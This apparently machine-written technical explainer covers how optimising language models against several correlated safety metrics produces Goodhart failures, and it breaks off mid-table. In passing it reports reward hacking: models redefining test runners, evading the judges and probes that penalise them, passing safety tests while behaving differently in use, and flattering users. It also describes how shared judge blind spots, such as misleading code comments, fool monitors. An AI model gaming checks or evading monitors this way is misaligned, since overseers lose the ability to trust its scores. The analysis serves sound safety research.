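# Training and selecting AI models against several correlated safety metrics

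## What safety metrics measure and how optimisation acts on them

Developers of large language models use several scores to judge how safe a model is. They count how often it refuses harmful requests, test whether it tells the truth, have other models grade its answers and run detectors that flag misconduct. They then use the same scores to train the model and to help choose which version to release. Using several scores should be safer than using one, because an unsafe model that passes one test may still fail another. How much this helps depends on whether the tests make errors on the same cases and on how hard the developer optimises against them.

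Suppose a developer uses three safety metrics. A refusal benchmark measures the share of 500 harmful requests that the model refuses. An honesty test asks the model factual questions, sometimes with a user pressing for the wrong answer. A model judge, a second language model with written instructions, reads a conversation and rates its safety from 0 to 10. The developer trains the model on the judge's ratings and the refusal score, saves twenty versions during training, and releases the one with the highest honesty score. All three scores now look good, and the developer has optimised all three, two through training and one through selection.

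A *metric* is any procedure that gives a model or a single response a safety score. This includes misbehaviour detectors, which flag bad conduct in a response. A detector is either a judge, which reads the text, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The *target quality* is what the developer cares about, such as whether the model is honest across all the uses people will put it to. Usually nobody can observe it directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores, reward signals and safety metrics as proxies, and warns that a score can rise while the property behind it stays in doubt. A metric's *error* is its score minus the target quality. If a judge gives 9 to a conversation that merits 5, its error is +4.

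A *bundle* is a set of metrics used together for one decision or training signal, and an *aggregation rule* turns their scores into a single number or verdict. The rule can be a mean, a weighted sum, the minimum, a deduction where the metrics disagree, or a separate pass mark for each metric. The choice of rule can change which candidate wins. A candidate with scores of 95, 90 and 40 beats one with 72 on all three metrics if the rule is the mean (75 to 72), but loses if the rule is the minimum (40 to 72). No standard bundle exists. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two public tests of refusal, standardise part of the evaluation, but Ulurmak and Kurban found no protocol covering several dimensions that developers apply consistently to leading models.

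### Training pressure and selection pressure

The best-known way to train on a metric is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences between answers and fits a *reward model* that predicts them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A judge or detector can replace the reward model or subtract a penalty from its score.

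Many recipes also charge the model for drifting from its starting point. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take the answers the new model gives, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the starting model. With a weight β on this penalty, the optimal model gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A large β holds the model near its starting point, and a small β lets the reward dominate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the statistical reason for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model learned its job.

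The penalty's benefit is less clear. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that its effect on the true score was similar to that of stopping training early, but cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the flaw. Some recent large-scale training omits the penalty.

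In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the developer scores them with a metric and keeps the top one. The model's weights don't change, but the output still moves away from the starting model, by a KL divergence that Gao and colleagues compute as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 6 for a thousand answers per prompt and only about 10 for sixty thousand.

RLHF is an example of *training pressure*, which changes a model's weights to raise its scores. Best-of-n is an example of *selection pressure*, which chooses among candidates without changing them. The candidates may be responses, saved versions of a model (checkpoints), training methods or whole models, and the number of candidates is the *search budget*. The developer with the honesty test had a search budget of twenty. An error that raises a candidate's score also makes it more likely to be chosen,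 so the winner's score tends to exceed its target quality. This excess is the *overstatement*.

Developers often use the same metric for both training and selection. Chatbot companies show users two answers and record which they prefer, and Lambert notes that some use these records to train later models while others use them only to compare models. In rejection sampling, the developer picks the top-scoring answers and then trains on them. A developer who changes the training data after each run in response to the honesty score is also optimising that score, even though it was never part of a reward. A *held-out metric*, which the developer keeps out of training to check the result, loses some of its value as a check each time the developer uses it to make a choice.

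### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which call for different remedies.

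The *regressional* mechanism arises from noise alone. If the score is the target quality plus a random error, selecting for a high score also selects for a favourable error. The checkpoint that scores highest for honesty out of twenty probably got there partly by luck. Gao and colleagues calculate the size of this effect when quality and noise are normally distributed. The share of a candidate's lead that reflects real quality equals the variance of the quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, a checkpoint that scores 10 points above the average is expected to be 5 points better. The top scorer is still the best choice, and more optimisation still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

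*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation leads the model to produce kinds of output on which nobody has checked the metric. A judge that learned from ordinary answers to associate warnings with care may give the highest score to an answer that consists almost entirely of warnings, with a dangerous instruction in the middle. Gao and colleagues make the same point about the length of answers. They expect this mechanism to be the main reason why the true score in their experiments first rose and then fell during optimisation. Simple regressional error cannot produce that pattern.

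In the *causal* case, the metric and the target are correlated in the data, but raising the metric does not raise the target. For example, safe models tend to apologise when they refuse, so a developer who rewards apologetic wording may get a model that apologises and then complies. This failure requires an intervention, so choosing among finished models cannot cause it, although that choice can still lead to regressional and extremal failure.

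*Adversarial* failure involves an agent with its own goals. For example, a model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and differently in use. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this and warned against extrapolating their results to stronger ones. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that even a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to evade the judges and probes that penalised it. Whether this counts as adversarial is debatable, because reinforcement learning favours any text that a judge fails to penalise, whether or not the model has its own aim, and because, as Ulurmak and Kurban rightly insist, a symptom does not identify the mechanism behind it.

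Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, regressional failure tends to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial failure, roughly in that order. If they are right, the fact that a metric or bundle of metrics works well under light optimisation is weak evidence that it will work well under heavy optimisation.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model chooses among three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the two common ones, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The worst answer therefore gets the highest reward, even though reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.8 over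 the model's ordinary output.

| Optimisation | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Training with KL weight 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Training with KL weight 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Best of 4 answers | 0.84 |
| Best of 100 answers | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation improves the output because the rare answer hardly ever comes up, but strong optimisation selects it. The metric is the same in every row, and a developer who checked it beforehand on a few dozen ordinary answers might well have missed the flaw.

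When training ends up on such an answer, the model is *reward hacking*, which means it gets a high training score without doing what the developer wanted to reward. In one task that Wong and colleagues built, the model earns reward when its code passes a set of tests, and it learns to redefine the function that runs them. They also list cases from leading developers, including models flattering users and using the test data to cheat on machine-learning tasks. They report a suggestion that reward hacking may help explain why agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026.

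*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy reward rules out hacking only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. The proof establishes that exploits exist, but how easily training finds them is an empirical question, and the design of a bundle of metrics might affect the answer.

### Three meanings of correlation

Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single metric and say only in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics. They don't specify how those metrics relate to one another, and "correlated" can mean three things. Two metrics have correlated *scores* if models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other. They have correlated *errors* if they are wrong on the same cases in the same direction, as when two judges both overrate polite answers. They have correlated *losses of accuracy* if training against one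 makes both less accurate.

Correlated scores are no defect in themselves. Take four models whose target quality is known, and three metrics, with each metric's error in brackets:

| Model | Target quality | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 62 (+2) | 59 (−1) | 63 (+3) |
| 2 | 70 | 68 (−2) | 73 (+3) | 67 (−3) |
| 3 | 80 | 78 (−2) | 77 (−3) | 77 (−3) |
| 4 | 90 | 92 (+2) | 91 (+1) | 93 (+3) |

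The scores of B and C both correlate strongly with those of A, at 0.97 for B and above 0.99 for C. But B's errors have a correlation of exactly 0 with A's, while C's have a correlation of exactly 1. A and B agree because both track the target well. Averaging them reduces the root-mean-square error to 1.5, from 2.0 for A and 2.2 for B, as the formula for the variance of an average predicts. Averaging A with C cancels none of the error, and the result is worse than A alone. A developer who dropped B as redundant would lose useful information.

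The correlation between metrics also depends on how much the models differ in target quality. If all four models had a target quality of 75 and the errors stayed the same, the correlation between scores on A and B would fall to 0, while the correlation between scores on A and C would be 1. Checkpoints from a single training run may be similar in quality, in which case their scores are better evidence of shared errors than scores from a wide range of models. If the models are not similar in quality, the developer needs an independent estimate of target quality, such as careful human review of a sample.

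Developers can measure how strongly metrics' scores and errors correlate before training starts, but they can measure *spillover*, the loss of accuracy that training against one metric causes in a held-out one, only afterwards. Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge and found that this judge's accuracy fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. Two judges may make unrelated mistakes on ordinary answers and still share a weakness that ordinary answers rarely expose, such as a tendency to pass cheating code when a comment makes it look harmless. The model can then learn during training to write such comments, which mislead both judges.

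## What averaging correlated metrics gains in theory

Suppose that J metrics score the same response on a common scale. The score from metric j is

s_j = q + e_j

where q is the response's target quality and e_j is the metric's error. A developer who averages the scores gets q + ē, where ē is the average of the J errors. Averaging leaves the target quality as it was, so a bundle beats a typical member only to the extent that errors cancel in ē.

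### How far the errors cancel

Let each error have mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the error correlation, averaged over all pairs of metrics. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) ordered pairs with an average covariance of ρσ². Dividing the total by J² gives

Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J

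Adding metrics shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.6 with five metrics and 0.525 with twenty, and it can't fall below 0.5 however many are added.

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/J. The *effective number of metrics* is the number of independent metrics that would do as well as the correlated ones in hand:

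J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

For positive ρ it can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 2 metrics | 5 metrics | 20 metrics | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The idea is much older than language models. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and noted that the upper limits on that number tend to be low. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies the formula to reward models and model judges, and notes that survey statisticians have long used the same algebra for clustered samples.

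Because ρ is an average over pairs, it can be low even when several metrics are near-duplicates. A developer might have five metrics with equal error variances. Three are judges built on the same language model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The average correlation is 0.27, and the effective number is 2.4. If the developer drops two of the three related judges, the remaining three metrics have an effective number of 3. The smaller set is more accurate because the plain average of all five gives three-fifths of the weight to judges that make nearly the same errors.

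Adding a metric with larger errors can also make the average worse. Suppose a developer takes the plain mean of two metrics. If their errors are independent, the mean is more accurate than the first metric alone as long as the second metric's typical error is less than 1.73 times the first's. This limit falls to 1.30 times at an error correlation of 0.5, and to 1.05 times at 0.9. Unequal weights can avoid this loss. Afrin and Shihab give the weights that minimise the variance, but the developer needs the error covariances to calculate them.

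### The optimizer's curse

So far the response was fixed. When a developer instead keeps the top scorer of K candidates, its score tends to be too high, even if each metric is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where a firm might pick the project with the highest estimated value.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let w be the winner, the candidate with the highest score s, and let b be the candidate with the highest target quality q. Since q_w is at most q_b and s_w is at least s_b, the winner's overstatement, s_w − q_w, is at least s_b − q_b, the error in b's score. That error averages zero because b depends only on the true qualities, not on the scores. The average overstatement therefore can't be negative, and it is positive if errors sometimes change which candidate wins.

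In Smith and Winkler's first example, three candidates are equally good, and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The selected candidate's score overstates its quality by 0.85 on average, or by 1.54 with ten candidates. The overstatement is smaller when the candidates differ in quality, because the best one is then selected more often. With three candidates, it is 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart. These two figures come from a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) to the original article, which printed 0.22 and 0.05. The curse is therefore a larger problem for a developer choosing among similar checkpoints than the original figures suggested.

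Errors can correlate across candidates as well as across metrics, and the two kinds of correlation have opposite effects. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's score is half a point too high on average. If the errors always match, as when a judge is equally lenient or harsh towards both candidates, neither gains an advantage and the winner's score is correct on average.

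Scoring all candidates on the same test questions makes use of this. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) chose among eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter language model using up to 64 different questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. The top score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own eight. Part of the difference comes from each configuration answering more questions in the shared test.

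A pass mark has a similar effect, even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The developer accepts the change only if it appears to be an improvement. It usually fails, but when it passes, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. Any aggregation rule that requires a candidate to clear a threshold on each metric also selects for favourable errors.

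### A worked example with 32 candidates

Suppose the candidates' target quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each metric's error is normal with variance 1 and independent of quality. If v is the variance of the bundle's average error, the bundle's score has variance 1 + v.

The expected maximum of 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.07, according to an approximation that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The winner's expected score is therefore 2.07 × √(1 + v). As with regressional Goodhart, only the share 1/(1 + v) of that lead reflects real quality. The rest is overstatement:

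winner's target quality = 2.07 / √(1 + v)

overstatement = 2.07 × v / √(1 + v)

| Metrics used | Effective number | v | Winner's target quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Five, ρ = 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 1.64 | 0.98 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| A perfect metric | – | 0 | 2.07 | 0 |

Adding four metrics at a correlation of 0.9 gains almost nothing. At 0.5, they cut the overstatement by a third but raise the winner's quality by only 12%. A developer with a single metric could get the same quality by searching about 60 candidates instead of 32, although the overstatement would then be 1.64. Averaging moderately correlated metrics therefore makes the scores more believable more than it improves the selected model. Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models are consistent with this.

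Searching over more candidates can cancel that benefit. With 1,000 candidates, the expected maximum is about 3.24, and the overstatement with five metrics at ρ = 0.5 rises to 1.54, more than a single metric produces with 32 candidates. Quality also keeps rising, because this model includes only regressional failure.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the scores as noisy estimates and combine them with a prior estimate of quality. In the example, that means multiplying the winner's score by 1/(1 + v). With five metrics at ρ = 0.5, the score of 2.62 becomes 1.64, which is correct on average. This doesn't change which candidate wins here, since all candidates start from the same prior and have equally noisy scores. The adjustment depends on knowing ρ. A developer who wrongly assumed independent errors would multiply by 1/1.2 and report 2.18, leaving more than half of the overstatement.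 Ben-Haim objects that the remedy requires somebody to supply the probability distributions.

The formulas are a special case of a result by Hu and Tang, who also checked it on real data. They had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and picked the best of four rewrites on a small set of test items. They then compared that rewrite's lead over the average rewrite on those items with its lead on separate items. Across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 items, the normal model predicted the ratio of the two leads with an average error of 0.064. It was too optimistic where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. With 16 test items, the best rewrite kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead on the separate items.

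### Bounds that don't require normal errors

Afrin and Shihab prove limits on the overstatement under weaker assumptions. They put the metrics on a common scale and fix the distribution from which the candidates are drawn. They split the bundle's error into an offset b, which is the same for every answer to a prompt, and a remainder z, which varies between answers and has mean zero. Their main assumption is that z is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that for some v and every number λ, the average of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²v/2). Roughly, large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The errors of different candidates need not be independent. For normal errors, v is the variance of the average error, which depends on the correlation between the metrics' errors.

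With K candidates, the bounds are

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K)

expected loss of quality ≤ 2√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm and the loss of quality is the gap between the winner and the best candidate in the pool. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, they replace log K with log(K/δ) in the first bound and with log(2K/δ) in the second.

The proof takes a few lines. For any positive λ, exp(λ · max z) is no larger than the sum of exp(λz) over all K candidates, and the average of that sum is at most K · exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ, with Jensen's inequality to move the average inside, gives

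E[max z] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The first bound follows because the winner's error can't exceed the largest error in the pool. For the second, the winner scores at least as high as the best candidate, so its error must exceed the best candidate's by at least the gap in quality between them. That difference in error is at most the largest error minus the smallest, and applying the same argument to −z bounds the smallest error.

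The bound grows slowly with the search budget K because K appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 32 candidates to 1,000 raises √(2 log K) from 2.63 to 3.72. A bundle lowers v but leaves the dependence on K unchanged. The offset b does not affect the loss of quality. If every judge is too lenient on medical questions, the scores for those questions are too high, but the leniency does not change which answer is chosen for any one of them.

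These upper bounds are fairly loose. For a single metric in the worked example, the overstatement is 1.46 against a bound of 2.63, and the lost quality is 0.61 against a bound of 5.27. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of bundle size, correlation and search budget with normal errors, and the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound. Hu and Tang warn against using √(2 log K) as an estimate when K is small. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the true expected maximum is 1.03. The square-root-of-log growth is exact in the limit only for the largest of many independent normal errors, and the selected candidate may not be the one with that error.

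The sub-Gaussian assumption matters a great deal. Viakhirev and colleagues derive upper bounds that need only finite variances. If the candidates' errors are independent and each has variance v, the expected maximum error is at most √(v(K − 1)/2) for K candidates. With v = 1, that is 3.9 for 32 candidates and 22.3 for 1,000, and some distributions with rare, very large errors come within 1% of this bound. A developer who knows the variance of the errors but nothing about their tails therefore can't assume that the expected maximum error grows slowly with the number of candidates. Heavy-tailed errors can also eliminate the benefit of averaging entirely.

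Afrin and Shihab extend the bounds to searches that use earlier scores, for example by proposing variations on whatever scored well. The assumption must then hold at each step, given the search's history so far. They say the extended bounds don't cover continued training against the bundle, because training can move the model towards answers on which the metrics are no longer accurate. The bounds therefore have limited relevance to training, as opposed to selection.

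### What disagreement can't show

Developers often treat disagreement among metrics as a warning and agreement as reassurance. To see when this works, split each error into two parts:

e_j = c + u_j

Here c is the error that all the metrics share on a given response, and u_j is specific to metric j. If all these parts are independent of one another and the u_j have equal variances, the variance of the average error is

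Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Now measure disagreement by the average squared distance of the J scores from their mean. Both q and c raise or lower all J scores together, so they cancel when the mean is subtracted. The expected disagreement is

E[D] = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Disagreement between metrics depends only on their specific errors, which averaging already reduces, so it does not reflect the shared error that averaging leaves in place. In the worked example with five metrics, expected disagreement is 0.8 when ρ = 0, 0.4 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 when ρ = 0.9. The metrics agree most at ρ = 0.9, where their average is least accurate, because each metric's total error is the same in all three cases. If the shared error stayed fixed and only the specific errors grew, disagreement and the error of the average would rise together.

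Judges can also disagree for a harmless reason. One judge may be consistently stricter than the others on a particular prompt, but that strictness cancels out when the developer compares answers to that prompt by their mean score. Afrin and Shihab keep a separate term for such offsets because putting the judges on a common scale overall doesn't guarantee that they match on each prompt.

No statistic computed from the scores alone can recover the error that the metrics share. Suppose five judges all give a polite answer 8 and a blunt one 6. The scores would be the same whether the polite answer was two points better or the answers were equally good and every judge added two points for politeness. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any mean-zero function to the target quality and subtracting it from every metric's error leaves every score unchanged.

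In the worked example with ρ = 0.5, each metric's scores have variance 2, and any two metrics' scores have covariance 1.5. These figures would be the same if target quality had variance 1.5 and the errors were independent with variance 0.5, or if every candidate were equally good and all the covariance came from shared error. The winner of 32 candidates has an expected score of 2.62 in all three cases, but its expected target quality is 1.64 in the first, 2.45 in the second and 0 in the third. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell which case applies, however many candidates the metrics have scored.

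There are two ways to separate quality from the errors that metrics share. One is to assume more about the structure of those errors. Afrin and Shihab point to CARE, which separates quality from shared influences on judges without any correct labels, but only if its structural assumptions hold. The other is to use a measure of quality from outside the set of metrics being averaged.

### Correcting with two outside measures

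An outside measure, which Afrin and Shihab call an *anchor*, might be a panel of human experts, a program that checks answers exactly, or a stronger judge outside the bundle. The developer subtracts the anchor's score from each metric's score and treats the difference as that metric's error.

If the anchor were perfect, this would reveal the shared error. A real anchor gives q + η, where η is its own error. Subtracting it adds −η to every metric's estimated error, so noise in the anchor looks exactly like error that the metrics share. If η is independent of the metrics' errors and has variance τ², the estimated variance of the average error is too high by τ², but the disagreement between metrics doesn't change. Suppose five metrics have fully independent errors of variance 1, and the developer checks them against an anchor whose error also has variance 1. The metrics' errors would appear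 to have a correlation of 0.5, and the developer would calculate an effective number of 1.67 instead of 5.

A second anchor can remove this distortion. The developer estimates the errors twice, once against each anchor, and takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates instead of the variance of one set. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the metrics' errors, the terms that contain η₁ and η₂ average to zero, and only the true error covariance remains. Afrin and Shihab tried this on simulated data in which the variance of the average error was 0.625. As they increased the anchor's noise variance from 0 to 1, the one-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

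The method is reliable only if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the metrics' errors. If the anchors share an error with each other but not with the metrics, that error stays in the estimate, and the bundle looks worse than it is. An error that the anchors share with the metrics is more dangerous because it makes the bundle look better than it is. For example, if both anchors reward politeness exactly as the judges in the bundle do, the subtraction removes that bias from both sets of estimates, and the bundle appears to have no shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge, and advise against treating two related language models as independent. However, no exact checker exists for qualities such as honesty in open-ended conversation, and human reviewers may share some of the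 judges' biases, particularly if the judges learned from human ratings.

Even suitable anchors give a useful guarantee only with a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab bound the winner's error without the sub-Gaussian assumption by combining the two-anchor estimate with a known range for the scores. To compute the bound, the developer scores pairs of answers to the same prompt with the bundle and both anchors, then adds a margin for sampling error to the estimated variance. With 80 pairs from a set of school mathematics problems, the margin was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. The resulting bounds were no tighter than those implied by the score range alone. Afrin and Shihab calculate that shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

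## Errors that adding metrics does not remove

Two kinds of error can remain after averaging, however many metrics the developer adds. A metric may be nearly right on most responses but extremely wrong on a few, and strong optimisation selects for those few. The metrics may also all omit some property that matters, so no score falls when the model gets worse in that respect.

### Rare, very large errors

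The tail of an error distribution describes how quickly large errors become rare. If an error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, it exceeds 3 about once in 740 cases and exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million. Under a *power law*, the probability of an error above x is proportional to x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 3, doubling x makes an error above x eight times rarer, however large x is. An error e is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(λx) · P(e > x) grows without limit for every positive λ. Every power law is heavy-tailed, and normal errors are light-tailed.

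*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty achieves when error is light-tailed and when it is heavy-tailed. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit. If error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, some models have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the starting model, but are no better in quality.

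One can construct such a model by choosing a large threshold t and raising the total probability of answers whose error exceeds t to c/t. These answers add at least about c to the average score. For example, if the error e satisfies P(e > x) = ½x^(−3) for x above 1, and c is 10, then with t = 1,000 one answer in a hundred has an error above 1,000. The KL divergence is 0.16, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two answers. With t = 100,000, the divergence falls to 0.0025, and the gain in score is no smaller. This happens because the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability increases, while the error grows in proportion to t.

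The effect of selection also depends on whether errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Suppose the developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, and keeps raising it. Kwa and colleagues prove, under slightly stronger conditions, that the expected quality of the kept answers rises without limit if errors are light-tailed, but returns to the level of an unselected answer if they are heavy-tailed. It can't fall below that level as long as errors are independent of quality, because a better answer is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

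El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between score and quality among answers that score above a cutoff. When quality and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as the cutoff rises. When quality is bounded and errors follow a power law, it becomes negative. A worse answer needs a larger error to reach the cutoff, and under a power law, errors that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse answers.

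As a rough limit on selection in such cases, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates, where r is the overall correlation between score and quality. That is about half when r = 0.9 and 14% when r = 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is too strict in other cases. In one example where quality also follows a power law, they found harm only when selecting about the top one in four million.

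Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety if the error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The metric is right on average at every level of quality. But an answer can score above 10 either by being ten standard deviations better than average or by being ordinary and having an error about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. The second is far more likely, so strong selection picks ordinary answers. Kwa and colleagues say expected quality approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The normal tail formula gives a limit of 1 instead, because better ordinary answers need smaller errors to pass the threshold. Either way, quality stops improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the worst answers have the heaviest error tails and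 stronger selection lowers expected quality without limit.

Dependence between errors and quality may be the more pressing problem in practice. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences to which one of the models gave unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They did not search all possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues still saw true scores fall under optimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that reward models' errors depend on quality.

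Most safety metrics have a fixed scale, which limits how large an error can be. A judge that rates answers from 0 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 10, and Kwa and colleagues say a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tail failure. Mistakes can still make up most of the top scores. If 0.1% of answers deserve a 10 and the judge mistakenly gives a 10 to another 1%, ten out of eleven answers with top marks are mistakes.

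### How the mean and the minimum treat large errors

Suppose that J metrics have independent errors and that P(e > x) = k · x^(−a) for large x. When a sum of power-law errors is very large, a single error is almost always responsible. The mean error exceeds x when the sum exceeds Jx, and any of the J errors can cause that:

P(mean error > x) ≈ J · k · (Jx)^(−a) = J^(1−a) · k · x^(−a)

Averaging J metrics makes large errors rarer by a factor of J^(a−1) but leaves the tail exponent at a. When a is 1, large errors become no rarer. If the metrics have different exponents, the average has the smallest of them, so adding a metric with a heavier tail makes sufficiently large errors more common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also warn that an average is as heavy-tailed as the heaviest-tailed error in it.

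The minimum score equals the target quality plus the smallest error. It is too high by more than x only if every metric is:

P(minimum error > x) = (k · x^(−a))^J = k^J · x^(−Ja)

Taking the minimum of J metrics therefore multiplies the exponent by J. If J is odd, taking the median multiplies it by (J + 1)/2, because the median is too high only when a majority of the metrics are.

This example uses five metrics with k = ½ and a = 3, whose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative. The last column assumes that 1% of each metric's large errors affect all five metrics at once.

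| Rule | Over 10 too high | Over 10 too low | Over 10 too high, 1% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Mean of five | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Median of five | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Minimum of five | 3 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200,000 |

If the metrics' errors are independent, taking the minimum score almost never lets a large error pass a bad answer, but it rejects good answers five times as often as a single metric does. Taking the median protects against both mistakes. Even a 1% overlap in the errors removes most of the advantage of the minimum or the median. If the metrics share all their large errors, neither the mean nor the minimum helps. An example of a shared error would be a phrase that makes every language-model judge give top marks.

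Limiting optimisation is the best defence against these errors. If 1 answer in 200,000 has such an error, a developer choosing among 16 answers would find one among them about once in 12,500 searches. Training offers less protection because it can make the rare answer common. For any number of independent metrics, the minimum error still follows a power law, so Kwa and colleagues' construction still works in principle.

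### A property that no metric covers

A bundle of metrics can also fail when every metric is perfectly accurate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The person gives a system a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system raises that score as far as the resources allow.

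In a simple example, a model has three attributes: refusal of harmful requests, factual accuracy and candour about its own mistakes. Its total quality is the sum of the three, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 81. The developer measures refusal and accuracy exactly, doesn't measure candour, and trains the model on the sum of the two scores.

| Stage of training | Refusal | Accuracy | Candour | Measured score | Total quality |
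|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
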